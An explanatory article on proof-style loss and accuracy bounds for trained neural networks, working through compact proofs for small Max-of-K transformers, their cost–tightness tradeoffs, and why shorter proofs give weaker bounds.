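# Proof-style loss bounds on trained neural networks and their use for verifying larger models

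## What is a proof-style loss bound?

A proof-style loss bound is a mathematically guaranteed limit on how badly one particular trained neural network performs, on average, over a precisely defined set of inputs. The limit can be on the network's loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse, or on its accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. The bound accounts for every input in the set, including those the network was never run on. Developers usually test a network only on a sample of examples held out of training, which doesn't establish how it behaves on other inputs.

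Engineers have proved properties of conventional software in a similar way for decades, though for very few large projects. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) applied the idea to the average performance of small networks that find the largest of a few integers. Most of the subject's terminology comes from that paper.

### Networks and scores

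Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a function that always gives the same output for the same input. We call this function M and write M(t) for its output on input t.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A transformer takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in a toy task they may be the integers from 0 to 63. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the sequence to another, in proportions that depend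 on the tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately, applying a non-linear function along the way. A final matrix converts the last vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the network's answer is the token with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

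A scoring function f grades the output by taking the correct label l and the output M(t) and returning a number. For accuracy, the number is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Log-loss is a finer measure. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 nats for 1/2, and 4.6 nats for 1/100, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

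Accuracy and log-loss both depend only on the gaps between logits. If ℓ_i is the logit of answer i and ℓ_l is the logit of the correct answer, the model is right exactly when ℓ_i − ℓ_l is negative for every wrong i, and the log-loss is log Σ exp(ℓ_i − ℓ_l), summed over all answers. A proof that bounds these gaps can therefore be used for either score, and Gross and colleagues expect the change from accuracy to log-loss to take only a little extra work.

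### The form of the theorem

An input distribution D assigns a probability to every pair of an input and its correct label. With D fixed, the theorem to be proved has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where E stands for the average over pairs (l, t) drawn from D. In words: the average score of this network on this distribution is at least b. For a loss, where small numbers are good, the inequality runs the other way, and the theorem states that the average loss is at most some number B.

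The distribution D is part of the claim. In Gross and colleagues' experiments with four integers from 0 to 63, D gives equal probability to each of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. D can also be a finite dataset. For example, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which extends the approach to a small language model, aims to bound the loss on the training dataset. The function f can likewise measure any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved.

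Several other kinds of evidence resemble such a theorem. A test score is an average over a sample, so any conclusion about untested inputs carries some probability of error. A local robustness proof covers the inputs near a single input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives an example consisting of a handwritten-digit classifier, one image, and a threshold for how far the image may change. Bounds on a training procedure, such as PAC-Bayes bounds in statistics, typically give statistical guarantees about the networks that a random training process produces, whereas a proof-style bound applies to one set of weights, regardless of how it was produced.

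Estimating a network's loss from a random sample takes much less work than proving a bound on it. In his interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan suggests that proofs matter if a network behaves very badly on some subset of inputs that is hard to find. Gross agrees that handling all the edge cases is one reason to want a proof. He gives another reason from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it carries out. A short proof of a good bound is hard to obtain without understanding the network, so the proof measures that understanding in a way that an automated system would find difficult to game.

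### The two parts of a certificate

The proof of a theorem of this form divides into a computation, C, and an argument, Q. The computation is a program that takes the weights of a network and returns a number. The argument establishes that, whatever weights one feeds into C, the number that comes out never exceeds the true average score of the network with those weights:

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))] for every network M′ of the given architecture.

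One then runs C on the network M and sets b = C(M). The certificate consists of Q and a record of that run. Gross tells Filan that his group writes C in PyTorch, a standard library for programming neural networks, and works out Q by hand, although a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments step by step) could be used for both.

Q establishes that a method is sound, meaning that its bound can never be better than the true performance. Soundness is important when a researcher builds C on a guess about the network's inner workings. If the guess is wrong, C returns a low number, which is less useful but still a valid bound.

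Some certificates for the same network take more work to check than others, and this work is usually measured by proof length. The argument Q is short, and writing down the network's weights takes far more room than any reasonable Q, so nearly all of the proof is the record of running C. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length by the amount of computation needed to run C. They report both how fast this amount grows with the size of the network and its inputs and how many floating-point operations (elementary additions and multiplications) it takes. They allow any proof system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length.

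The measure excludes the labour of finding the proof, even though somebody may spend months studying a network before writing a C that runs in a second. That is sensible if the purpose is to measure how far an explanation compresses the network's behaviour, but a company that wanted certificates for its products would have to pay for the months of study as well.

### Sixteen inputs by hand

A classifier small enough to check on paper makes these definitions concrete. The input is a pair of numbers, each 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the correct answer is the larger of the two. There are sixteen pairs, all equally likely. The classifier has four weights, one for each number:

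w(0) = 1, w(1) = 0.5, w(2) = 2, w(3) = 4.

Given a pair (a, b), it starts with four logits at zero, adds w(a) to the logit of a and w(b) to the logit of b, and answers with the number whose logit is highest. For the pair (3, 0) the logit of 3 is 4, the logit of 0 is 1 and the other two are zero, so the answer is 3, which is right. For (0, 1) the logit of 0 is 1 and the logit of 1 is only 0.5, so the answer is 0, which is wrong. Here are all the answers:

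| First number | Second is 0 | Second is 1 | Second is 2 | Second is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Filling in the table amounts to a brute-force proof. C runs the classifier on every possible input and returns the fraction of correct answers, which is 14/16, or 87.5%. Q is trivial because the number C returns is the accuracy by definition. Tightness here means the ratio of the bound to the true accuracy, so a brute-force proof has a tightness of 1, the highest possible.

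The other extreme is an empty proof. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so a C that ignores the weights and returns 0 is sound and takes almost no compute. A true but useless bound like this is called vacuous.

A proof between the two extremes checks some of the inputs and counts the rest as failures. Suppose C runs only the eight pairs that begin with 2 or 3. All eight are right, so the accuracy is at least 8/16, or 50%, whatever happens on the other eight. Adding the four pairs that begin with 1 gives three more right answers and raises the bound to 11/16. If the prover already knows where the errors are and skips them, each run adds exactly 1/16 until the bound reaches the true accuracy of 14/16. Plotted against compute, this bound rises in a straight line from zero to the true accuracy and then stays flat. Gross describes this line to Filan as the baseline for a proof with no understanding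 in it. A proof that uses knowledge of the network should give a better bound for the same compute.

The toy classifier shows how that can happen. Its weights mostly grow with the numbers, so larger numbers mostly win. For each m = 0, 1, 2, 3, C tests whether w(m) is greater than zero and greater than the weight of every smaller number. If m passes, C counts all 2m + 1 pairs whose larger number is m as correct. If m fails, C counts them all as wrong. The argument Q shows that the classifier is right on every pair whose larger number m has passed. If the other number j is smaller, the logit of m is w(m), which is higher than the logit of j, w(j), and higher than the remaining logits, which are zero. If both numbers are m, its logit is 2w(m), which is positive, and the rest are zero. This argument holds for any values of the four weights.

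On the weights above, 0, 2 and 3 pass and 1 fails. The bound is (1 + 5 + 7)/16 = 13/16, or 81%, which is 93% of the true accuracy. C misses one correct answer, on the pair (1, 1), because it treats all pairs with maximum 1 alike. But it needs only four tests, while the brute-force proof runs the classifier sixteen times. With a thousand numbers instead of four, C would need a thousand tests and brute force would need a million runs. A compact proof is a proof like this one, which takes much less computation to check than brute force because it uses structure found in the network.

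The case-by-case layout also works when the sixteen pairs are not equally likely. The same tests still hold, and the bound becomes the total probability of the pairs whose larger number is 0, 2 or 3. This bound may be much worse. If nearly all the probability lies on pairs whose larger number is 1, the bound is close to zero, even though the classifier still gets (1, 1) right.

Networks with longer inputs require a better method than brute force. There are v^k possible sequences of k tokens from a vocabulary of size v, so each additional token multiplies the number of runs by v. Running a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 on every three-token sequence would take 125 trillion runs.

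### From log-loss to accuracy

The brute-force proof works the same way for loss as for accuracy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* notes that running the network on every data point gives a perfect bound but takes the most computation. For the toy classifier, the average log-loss over the sixteen pairs is 0.39 nats.

Partial checking is less effective for a loss bound than for an accuracy bound, because log-loss has no upper limit. An unchecked input counts as at most one mistake in an accuracy bound, but it could in principle add any amount to a loss bound, so the prover must first find a cap on its loss. In the toy case, every logit is the sum of at most two weights and lies between 0 and 8, which limits the loss on any pair to log(1 + 3e⁸), or about 9.1 nats. Checking the eight pairs that begin with 2 or 3 and assigning 9.1 nats to each of the others gives a bound of about 4.6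 nats on the average loss. Guessing at random among four answers gives a loss of only 1.39 nats, so this bound is vacuous, even though the same eight runs certified an accuracy of 50%.

A small enough upper bound on the expected loss also gives a useful lower bound on the accuracy, by Markov's inequality. Losses are never negative, so if a share p of the inputs each have a loss of at least a, those inputs alone contribute at least p × a to the average. Hence p is at most the average divided by a. If the expected log-loss is proved to be at most 0.01 nats, for example, we can bound how often the correct answer gets a probability of 1/2 or less. This happens exactly when the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693, so it happens on at most 0.01/0.693, or about 1.4%, of the inputs. On all the others, the correct answer has more than half of the probability, so the network is right. The accuracy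 is therefore at least about 98.6%. Similarly, the correct answer gets a probability of 1/10 or less only when the loss is at least log 10, or about 2.303, which happens on at most 0.01/2.303, or about 0.43%, of the inputs.

The toy classifier's average loss of 0.39 nats implies only that its accuracy is at least 44%, half the true figure. This bound is loose partly because Markov's inequality allows for the worst distribution of losses consistent with the average. The threshold also contributes, because a network can be right while giving its answer a probability below one half. On the pair (1, 1), for example, the toy classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.475 and still ranks it first. Accuracy gives no upper bound on average loss, because a single wrong answer, given with enough confidence, can make the average loss arbitrarily large while barely changing the accuracy.

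The slack in converting a loss bound into an accuracy bound matters less when the loss is small. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four integers, reaching an average training loss of about 0.004 nats and an average training accuracy of 99.92%. If 0.004 had been a proved bound on the average loss over all inputs, Markov's inequality would have guaranteed an accuracy of 99.4%, about half a percentage point below the measured accuracy. Gross and colleagues chose to bound the accuracy directly instead.

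## How was the accuracy of a small transformer proved?

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether it is possible to prove something useful about a trained network's behaviour on all its inputs with less work than running it on every one. They chose a task small enough that brute force could give the true accuracy, so that they could compare every shorter proof with it. In this task, called Max-of-K, the network has to find the largest of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. In the main experiment K is 4, the longest sequence for which the brute-force proof was practical.

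### The network and its three paths

The network is a transformer with 32-entry vectors, one attention layer and no MLP layers. The attention layer has a single head, whereas larger models run many side by side. Gross and colleagues trained each of the 151 copies from a different random starting point, on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible ones. Training a copy took less than one CPU-hour. The copies' average accuracy on all possible sequences is 99.92%, the same as in training.

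The network produces its answer at the last position of the sequence, and the token there is called the query token. In the input (10, 25, 40, 7), the query token is 7. The network turns each token into a vector that encodes the token and its position. The head compares the query token's vector with the vector at each position, which yields four attention scores. A softmax converts these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each position then contributes to the 64 logits in proportion to its weight. The query token's vector also contributes to the logits without passing through the head.

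Apart from the softmax, all these steps are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. One can therefore multiply the matrices together in advance and write the network as three paths. The QK circuit, named after the head's query and key matrices, determines the attention scores. The OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, determines what a position adds to each logit when it receives attention. The direct path is the contribution that bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues also separated the effect of a token from the effect of its position in the QK and OV circuits, which reduces the whole network to five tables of numbers:

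| Table | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK, tokens | 64 × 64 | attention score for a query token and another token |
| QK, positions | 64 × 4 | attention score for a query token and a position |
| OV, tokens | 64 × 64 | what an attended token adds to each logit |
| OV, positions | 4 × 64 | what an attended position adds to each logit |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | what a query token adds to each logit |

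These 12,800 numbers and the softmax are enough to work out the network's answer on any input.

### The learned algorithm

Gross and colleagues studied one of the networks by hand and then checked that the same description held for all 151. In the token part of the QK circuit, the attention score hardly depends on the query token and rises steadily with the size of the key token, by 1.236 per step on average. After the softmax, a token therefore receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the token one smaller. In the sequence (12, 38, 40, 5), 40 receives about twelve times as much attention as 38, with about 92% of the attention on 40, about 8% on 38 and almost none on the other two.

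The OV circuit copies the attended token by raising that token's logit an average of 21.7 more than any other token's. The network finds the maximum by attending to the largest token and outputting whatever it attends to. Copying fails for tokens below about 7, which raise another token's logit more than their own. This hardly affects accuracy, because all four numbers are below 7 in only about 0.01% of sequences.

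The remaining tables matter little. When the researchers set the position part of the QK circuit to zero, the average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is called an ablation in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers replace part of a network, usually with zeros, average values, or values from another input, and check whether the network still performs well. If it does, that is evidence that the part is unimportant, but it doesn't prove anything about the original network.

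Gross and colleagues get a proof by replacing the component with the values that would hurt performance most, which they call a pessimal ablation. If the model still answers correctly with these values, it must also do so with the real ones. For example, the position part of the OV circuit adds a weighted average of four numbers to each logit gap. The program C finds the most harmful of the four and computes the bound as if all the attention fell on that position. No real input produces such attention, but the bound is sound because a weighted average can't be more harmful than its most harmful term.

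### A proof that checks mixtures through their extremes

For K = 4, the brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) floating-point operations. The number of operations is proportional to v^(K+1) × K × d, where v is the size of the vocabulary and d is the width of the vectors. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once.

Gross and colleagues needed a rule for bounding the head's output that kept a realistic share of the attention on the maximum. The output is a weighted average over the tokens, so a simpler method is to assume that all the attention falls on the most harmful token in the sequence. That assumption gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because a network with no attention on the maximum cannot identify it.

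The rule relies on "pure sequences", which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token, and one other token, repeated as often as necessary. In the earlier sequence (10, 25, 40, 7), the maximum is 40 and the query token is 7, which leaves 10 and 25. Replacing 25 with 10 gives the pure sequence (10, 10, 40, 7), and replacing 10 with 25 gives (25, 25, 40, 7). If the network is right on both, it must be right on the original.

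To see why, pick any wrong answer and consider the gap between its logit and the logit of 40, which has to be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tokens affect the gap as follows. Token 40 has an attention weight of 6 (before the softmax divides by the total) and contributes −10 to the gap. Token 7 has weight 1 and contributes 0, token 10 has weight 1 and contributes +20, and token 25 has weight 2 and contributes +4. The gap is the weighted sum of the contributions divided by the total weight:

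| Sequence | Weighted sum | Total weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 40, 7) | −60 + 0 + 20 + 20 = −20 | 9 | −2.2 |
| (25, 25, 40, 7) | −60 + 0 + 8 + 8 = −44 | 11 | −4.0 |
| (10, 25, 40, 7) | −60 + 0 + 20 + 8 = −32 | 10 | −3.2 |

For the mixed sequence, the weighted sum is halfway between the other two sums, and the total weight is halfway between the other two totals. Its quotient therefore lies between the other two quotients and is negative if they are. If the two positions receive different amounts of attention, the mixed sequence is no longer exactly halfway, but its weighted sum and total weight shift by the same proportion, so its quotient still lies between the other two. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax. The direct path doesn't affect this result, because it depends only on the query token, which is the same in all three sequences. A sequence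 with three free tokens requires applying this argument more than once.

Token order also matters slightly, through the position part of the QK circuit. The argument Q shows that in the worst order, the copies of the third token always occupy either the positions that draw the most attention or those that draw the least. C therefore tries both orders for each pure sequence and keeps the worse result.

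Gross and colleagues describe the construction as a convex relaxation. They enlarge the set of inputs to include impossible ones, such as a sequence whose position effects all come from the worst position, and define a score on this larger set that is never better than the network's true score. They then prove that the score is lowest on a small set of boundary cases, here the pure sequences in their two orders. They do this search for the minimum once, by hand, in Q, instead of leaving it to a program that would repeat it on every run, as in ordinary optimisation. C therefore only has to insert a given network's weights into the boundary cases.

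For K = 4 there are 178,816 combinations of a maximum, a query token, a third token and a number of copies, about 1/94 of the number of sequences. C uses the results for these combinations to count correct sequences. Suppose the maximum is 40, the query token is 7, and the other two tokens are smaller than 40. There are 3 places for the 40 and 40² choices for the other two tokens, so there are 4,800 sequences. If 38 of the 40 possible third tokens pass the test, C counts as correct the 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences whose other two tokens are both among those 38. It counts the remaining 468 as wrong, although the network may well be right on most of them.

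C calculates the five tables once and reuses intermediate results, so the proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), four million times fewer than brute force. The number of operations grows as v³K², which is why the proof is called cubic. The average bound over the 151 networks is 95.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points.

### Proofs below cubic cost

The cubic proof uses only two of the researchers' findings, the division into paths and the fact that position matters little. For the amount of computation to grow more slowly than v³, C must avoid checking every combination of maximum, query token and third token. To achieve this, Gross and colleagues used the algorithm the model had learned.

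Because attention grows with the size of a token, tokens far below the maximum have little effect on the answer, and C can treat them together. For a given maximum, query token and number of other tokens, C takes a gap g and considers every possible value of those other tokens that is at least g below the maximum. It assumes the worst attention score and the worst OV contribution in that group, even if they belong to different tokens. If the model's answer is still right, C counts all the sequences built from such tokens as correct. It counts sequences as wrong if any of the other tokens is closer to the maximum.

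Typical figures for the network that the researchers studied by hand show how large the gap must be. Full attention on the maximum usually puts its logit at least 7 ahead of any other. Full attention on a smaller token could raise a wrong logit by about 43 relative to the right one. At a gap of 1, the smaller token receives about a third of the attention that the maximum does, which reduces the 43 to about 13. This is still more than 7, so the test fails. At a gap of 2, the figure is about 3.6 and the test passes, if we ignore the small contributions of position and the direct path. Three copies of the token would triple this to about 11, so the gap would then have to be 3. The actual proofs mostly use gaps between 1 and 5, and they leave out about 6.9% of the sequences.

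The simplest search for these gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the work of finding a proof doesn't count towards its length. The proof only has to store the gaps and verify that they work.

**The mean+diff trick.** The direct path poses a similar problem. It adds 64 numbers to the logits for each query token, and combining them with the OV contribution of each possible maximum would take v³ additions. C could instead find the worst contribution of each path separately and add the two. The resulting bound is sound but often much too loose, because the two worst cases may be incompatible.

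A small example shows the problem and the remedy. Let f depend on x and y, let g depend on y and z, and suppose we want a lower bound on f + g without trying every combination of all three. Each variable takes the values 1 and 2:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f at x = 1 and x = 2 | 10 and 11 | 0 and 4 |
| g at z = 1 and z = 2 | −10 and −9 | 3 and 4 |

The true minimum of the sum is 10 − 10 = 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, which no single input can reach because it takes f at y = 2 and g at y = 1. The mean+diff trick first replaces f by its average over x, which is 10.5 at y = 1 and 2 at y = 2. Adding the smallest g at each y gives 0.5 and 5, so the minimum is 0.5. Since f falls at most 2 below its average, we subtract 2 to correct for the replacement, which gives a bound of −1.5. This is much closer to the true minimum than −10, and we never had to consider x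 and z together.

The trick always gives a valid bound, but the bound is tight only if f varies little with x. In the Max-of-K networks, x corresponds to the query token, y to the output token and z to the maximum. The direct path mostly adds the same preference for large numbers whatever the query token is, so its average is a good substitute. The basic sub-cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 70.2% with the trick, but only 34.9% without it.

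**Low-rank approximation.** Calculating each full 64 × 64 table also takes on the order of v²d operations. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and a singular value gives its size. For the token part of the QK circuit, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the table is almost entirely one piece. That piece's column (over query tokens) is nearly constant, and its row (over attended tokens) rises with the size of the token. C can calculate with this piece exactly and needs only an upper limit on the effect of the rest.

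One such limit is that two entries in the same row of a matrix can differ by at most √2 times the matrix's largest singular value. For a remainder with a singular value of 13, that is about 18.5. The head divides its scores by √32 before the softmax, which reduces the limit to 3.3. Increasing a token by one adds only 1.236 to its scaled score, so C has to allow for the remainder cancelling an advantage of more than two steps. This doesn't happen in the real network, but the proof can't rule it out without much more computation.

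Gross and colleagues obtained better limits with what they call the max row-diff trick. To bound the difference between two entries of a product aB, where a is a row of numbers, the trick takes the largest difference within each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of the corresponding entry of a, and adds up the results. If a is (1, 1) and the rows of B are (3, 5) and (1, 0), the product is (4, 5), with a difference of 1, but the trick gives 2 + 1 = 3. It overestimates because the differences in the two rows have opposite signs and partly cancel in the product, while the trick adds their sizes. In a longer chain of matrices, such overestimates compound.

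Gross and colleagues combined ten ways of handling the remainder in the QK circuit with five for the direct path, and used each combination with and without mean+diff. These 100 sub-cubic strategies, brute force and the cubic proof make up the study's 102 strategies. All of them multiply out the OV circuit, for which the researchers found no bound that takes little compute.

### Costs and bounds for four numbers

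The table's figures are averages over the 151 networks and come from the paper's last revision, submitted in December 2024. Gross and colleagues rounded the operation counts to the nearest power of two. The low-rank and quadratic proofs are sub-cubic proofs that also use less computation for the paths named in the table.

| Proof | Growth of cost | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
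| Brute force | v^(K+1)Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²K² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The step from brute force to the cubic proof offers by far the best tradeoff, cutting computation by a factor of four million while lowering the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts computation by a factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The proofs in the rows below that save almost no computation at this model size. The vocabulary size v is only twice the vector width d, so replacing v²d with vd² in one term only halves that term, and the v²d term for the OV circuit remains in every row. These proofs would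 save much computation only in a network whose vocabulary is much larger than its width, as in language models, and only if someone found a more efficient way to handle the OV circuit.

Even 28% is not a vacuous bound, because a program that always answered 63 would be right on only about 6% of the sequences. Some strategies did fail, however. When the researchers used singular value decomposition alone to bound the direct path, they certified only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

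All these figures are for uniformly random sequences, and Q treats the weights as real numbers, leaving the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to later work. The figures are also limited to what worst-case reasoning can establish. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, has looked at an alternative that gives no guarantee. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* comes with a draft by Gabriel Wu that describes a heuristic estimate for the same network.

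### Longer sequences

Since Q holds for any weights, the same program can certify networks that nobody has studied individually. Gross and colleagues tested this on 604 further networks, trained with longer sequences and in one case a larger vocabulary:

| K | Vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
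| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

At K = 20, the brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proofs for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers took less than two minutes. From K = 4 to K = 20, the computation needed grows about sixteen-fold for the cubic proofs and by a factor of about 2¹⁰¹ for brute force.

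Nobody can calculate the accuracy of these networks exactly, so the researchers estimated it from a sample. For K = 20, the estimate is 99.5%.

The cubic bound falls as the sequences get longer. One likely reason is that C counts a sequence as certified only if all its free tokens pass the test, and a sequence of twenty numbers can have nineteen free tokens. The decline is gentle, though, and the experiment is good evidence that compact proofs can handle an enormous number of inputs. It is much weaker evidence about larger networks, because all 755 networks in the study have one layer and one head.

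### Does a shorter proof contain more understanding?

To measure how much of a network a proof explains and how much is merely looked up, Gross and colleagues count how many numbers one would still need to know to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure assumed in the proof were correct. They call this count the proof's unexplained dimensionality.

The brute-force proof treats the network as an unknown function that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ inputs, so its unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof explains how the five tables combine but not the 12,800 numbers in them, so its unexplained dimensionality is about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions because they replace parts of the tables with simpler descriptions.

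Shorter proofs thus tend to leave less unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. The OV circuit fits this view, since they couldn't shorten its part of the proof and also can't fully explain how its matrices produce the behaviour. They can also learn about the network from which proof strategies succeed. For instance, replacing the direct path by its average over query tokens barely changes the bound, which shows that the direct path depends little on the query token. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

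The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. Within the sub-cubic group, unexplained dimensionality varies by a factor of about two, while the bounds range from 70% to almost zero. This is unsurprising, since unexplained dimensionality is calculated as if the assumed structure were correct. A proof based on a poor description of the network can therefore leave as few numbers unexplained as one based on a good description.

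The tightness of the bound is a better test of whether the description is faithful to what the network does. The low-rank proofs describe the QK circuit as a single piece, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. Gross and colleagues measured this accuracy by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages 620. When they kept the type of proof, and therefore its length, fixed, networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds.

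The trend is clearest for the strategy that bounds the remainder by its largest singular value. There, a straight-line fit accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41), compared with 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer sequences. The effect is fairly small, with the fitted tightness rising by about five percentage points from a network one standard deviation below the average ratio to a network one standard deviation above it. Part of the relationship follows from the design of the proof, because a larger second singular value directly increases the error that C has to allow for. The experiment confirms that this inaccuracy loosens the bound, but most of the variation between networks has other causes.

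## Why do shorter proofs give weaker bounds?

A proof gets shorter by leaving calculations out. Wherever C leaves one out, it must use the worst possible result instead. Doing this once usually weakens the bound only a little, but a short proof does it a great many times, and its bound has to hold even if all the worst results occur together.

Suppose that 10,000 small errors affect a logit gap, and that each is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others. Most of the errors cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is below 1 in 10²¹ (by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent terms strays far from its average). But if C calculates only the size of each error, it must allow for a sum of 100, because the signs might all agree. The ratio of the worst-case sum to the typical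 sum grows with the square root of the number of errors. For a million errors of the same size, the typical sum is about 10 and the worst is 10,000.

A prover can't rely on the worst case being improbable, because the theorem concerns one set of weights that training has already fixed, and a proof can't assume that they behave like random numbers. C could find the total by adding up the 10,000 errors in 10,000 steps, but this becomes impractical when each error results from many interactions, as in a long product of matrices.

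### One error term, bounded in four ways

Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum with one term for each dimension the matrices share. In the Max-of-K networks, the token part of the QK circuit is a product of four matrices, and each adjacent pair shares 32 dimensions, so each entry is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If each term were +1 or −1 at random, the sum would typically be about 181 in magnitude, but the worst case would be 32,768, or 181 times as much. With 4,096 dimensions instead of 32, the worst case would be about 262,000 times the typical one.

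Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make the QK part of their proof as short as possible. The shortest proof would apply the low-rank approximation to each of the four matrices separately and bound the remainders without multiplying them together. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk by Gross, gives the size of the resulting error term under four methods. The term is the largest difference between two entries in the same row, which limits how far the remainder can shift attention from one token to another.

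| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and find the difference | 1.8 |
| Multiply everything out and double the largest absolute value | 2.0 |
| Multiply out part of the product and use the max row-diff trick for the rest | 5.7 |
| Use the max row-diff trick matrix by matrix | 97 |

The second method is crude, but it loses almost no tightness because the cancellation has already happened in the multiplication. The last method multiplies nothing out, so the trick's overestimates compound over three steps, by a factor of about 3.8 per step. The final figure is 54 times the true one, which makes the accuracy bound trivial.

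If the same factor applied to ten more matrices, the overestimate would grow more than 600,000-fold. Topos Institute lists this exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems for larger networks.

Filan objects that one could just multiply the matrices, which takes little computation compared with running every input. Gross agrees, and thinks the multiplication would be feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000. The difficulty comes from the non-linear functions that most networks have between their matrices. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without such functions, a single product works for every input. With 32 ReLUs side by side, the input determines which of them output zero, so there may be up to 2³² (4.3 billion) different products. Computing them all could take as long as running the network on every input.

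### From assumed error to lost accuracy

An overestimated error lowers the accuracy bound because C has to give up on close cases. In the sub-cubic proofs, C certifies a sequence only if every number below the maximum is at least some gap g below it. We can work out how much of the input set survives. For a maximum m of at least g, there are (m − g + 2)⁴ − (m − g + 1)⁴ such sequences of four numbers. When we add these up over all values of m, nearly all the terms cancel, and the share of sequences that C can hope to certify comes to almost exactly ((65 − g)/64)⁴:

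| Gap required | Largest possible bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 40 | 2% |

The attention score rises by 1.236 for each step in token size, so assuming an extra error of 12 in the scores would widen the gap the proof needs by about ten steps. A proof that could have used a gap of 2 would then need a gap of 12, and its best possible bound would fall from 94% to 47%, even if the real network never made an error that large.

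Shorter proofs give weaker bounds partly because they treat tokens in groups, and not only because they leave matrix terms over. The basic sub-cubic proof multiplies out all five tables, so it has no remainders to bound, and its bound is 25 percentage points below the cubic proof's because it groups tokens. Replacing the QK table with its largest piece lowers the bound by only another 2.7 points. The quadratic QK proof, which uses even less computation on the same remainder, certifies less than half as much as the low-rank one. The reduction due to the remainder therefore depends heavily on how much of it C still has the compute to multiply out.

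### Why more understanding goes with worse bounds

Across the 102 strategies, proofs that use more knowledge of the network tend to give weaker bounds. The brute-force proof uses no such knowledge and its bound is exact, while the proofs that use everything the researchers learned about the network certify 70% at best. This seems to contradict the finding that a more accurate description of the network gives a tighter bound.

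Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a hospital that takes the most serious cases can have a higher death rate than its neighbours even if every patient has a better chance of surviving there. Here, the researchers used their knowledge of the network mainly to shorten proofs, and shorter proofs give weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same type and length, a more accurate description of the network still gives a tighter bound.

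A fair comparison for these bounds is a proof of the same length that uses no understanding of the model. A brute-force proof as long as the cubic proof could check about four of the 16.8 million sequences, and one as long as the basic sub-cubic proof could not finish checking a single sequence. The 95% and 70% bounds are both far better than that baseline.
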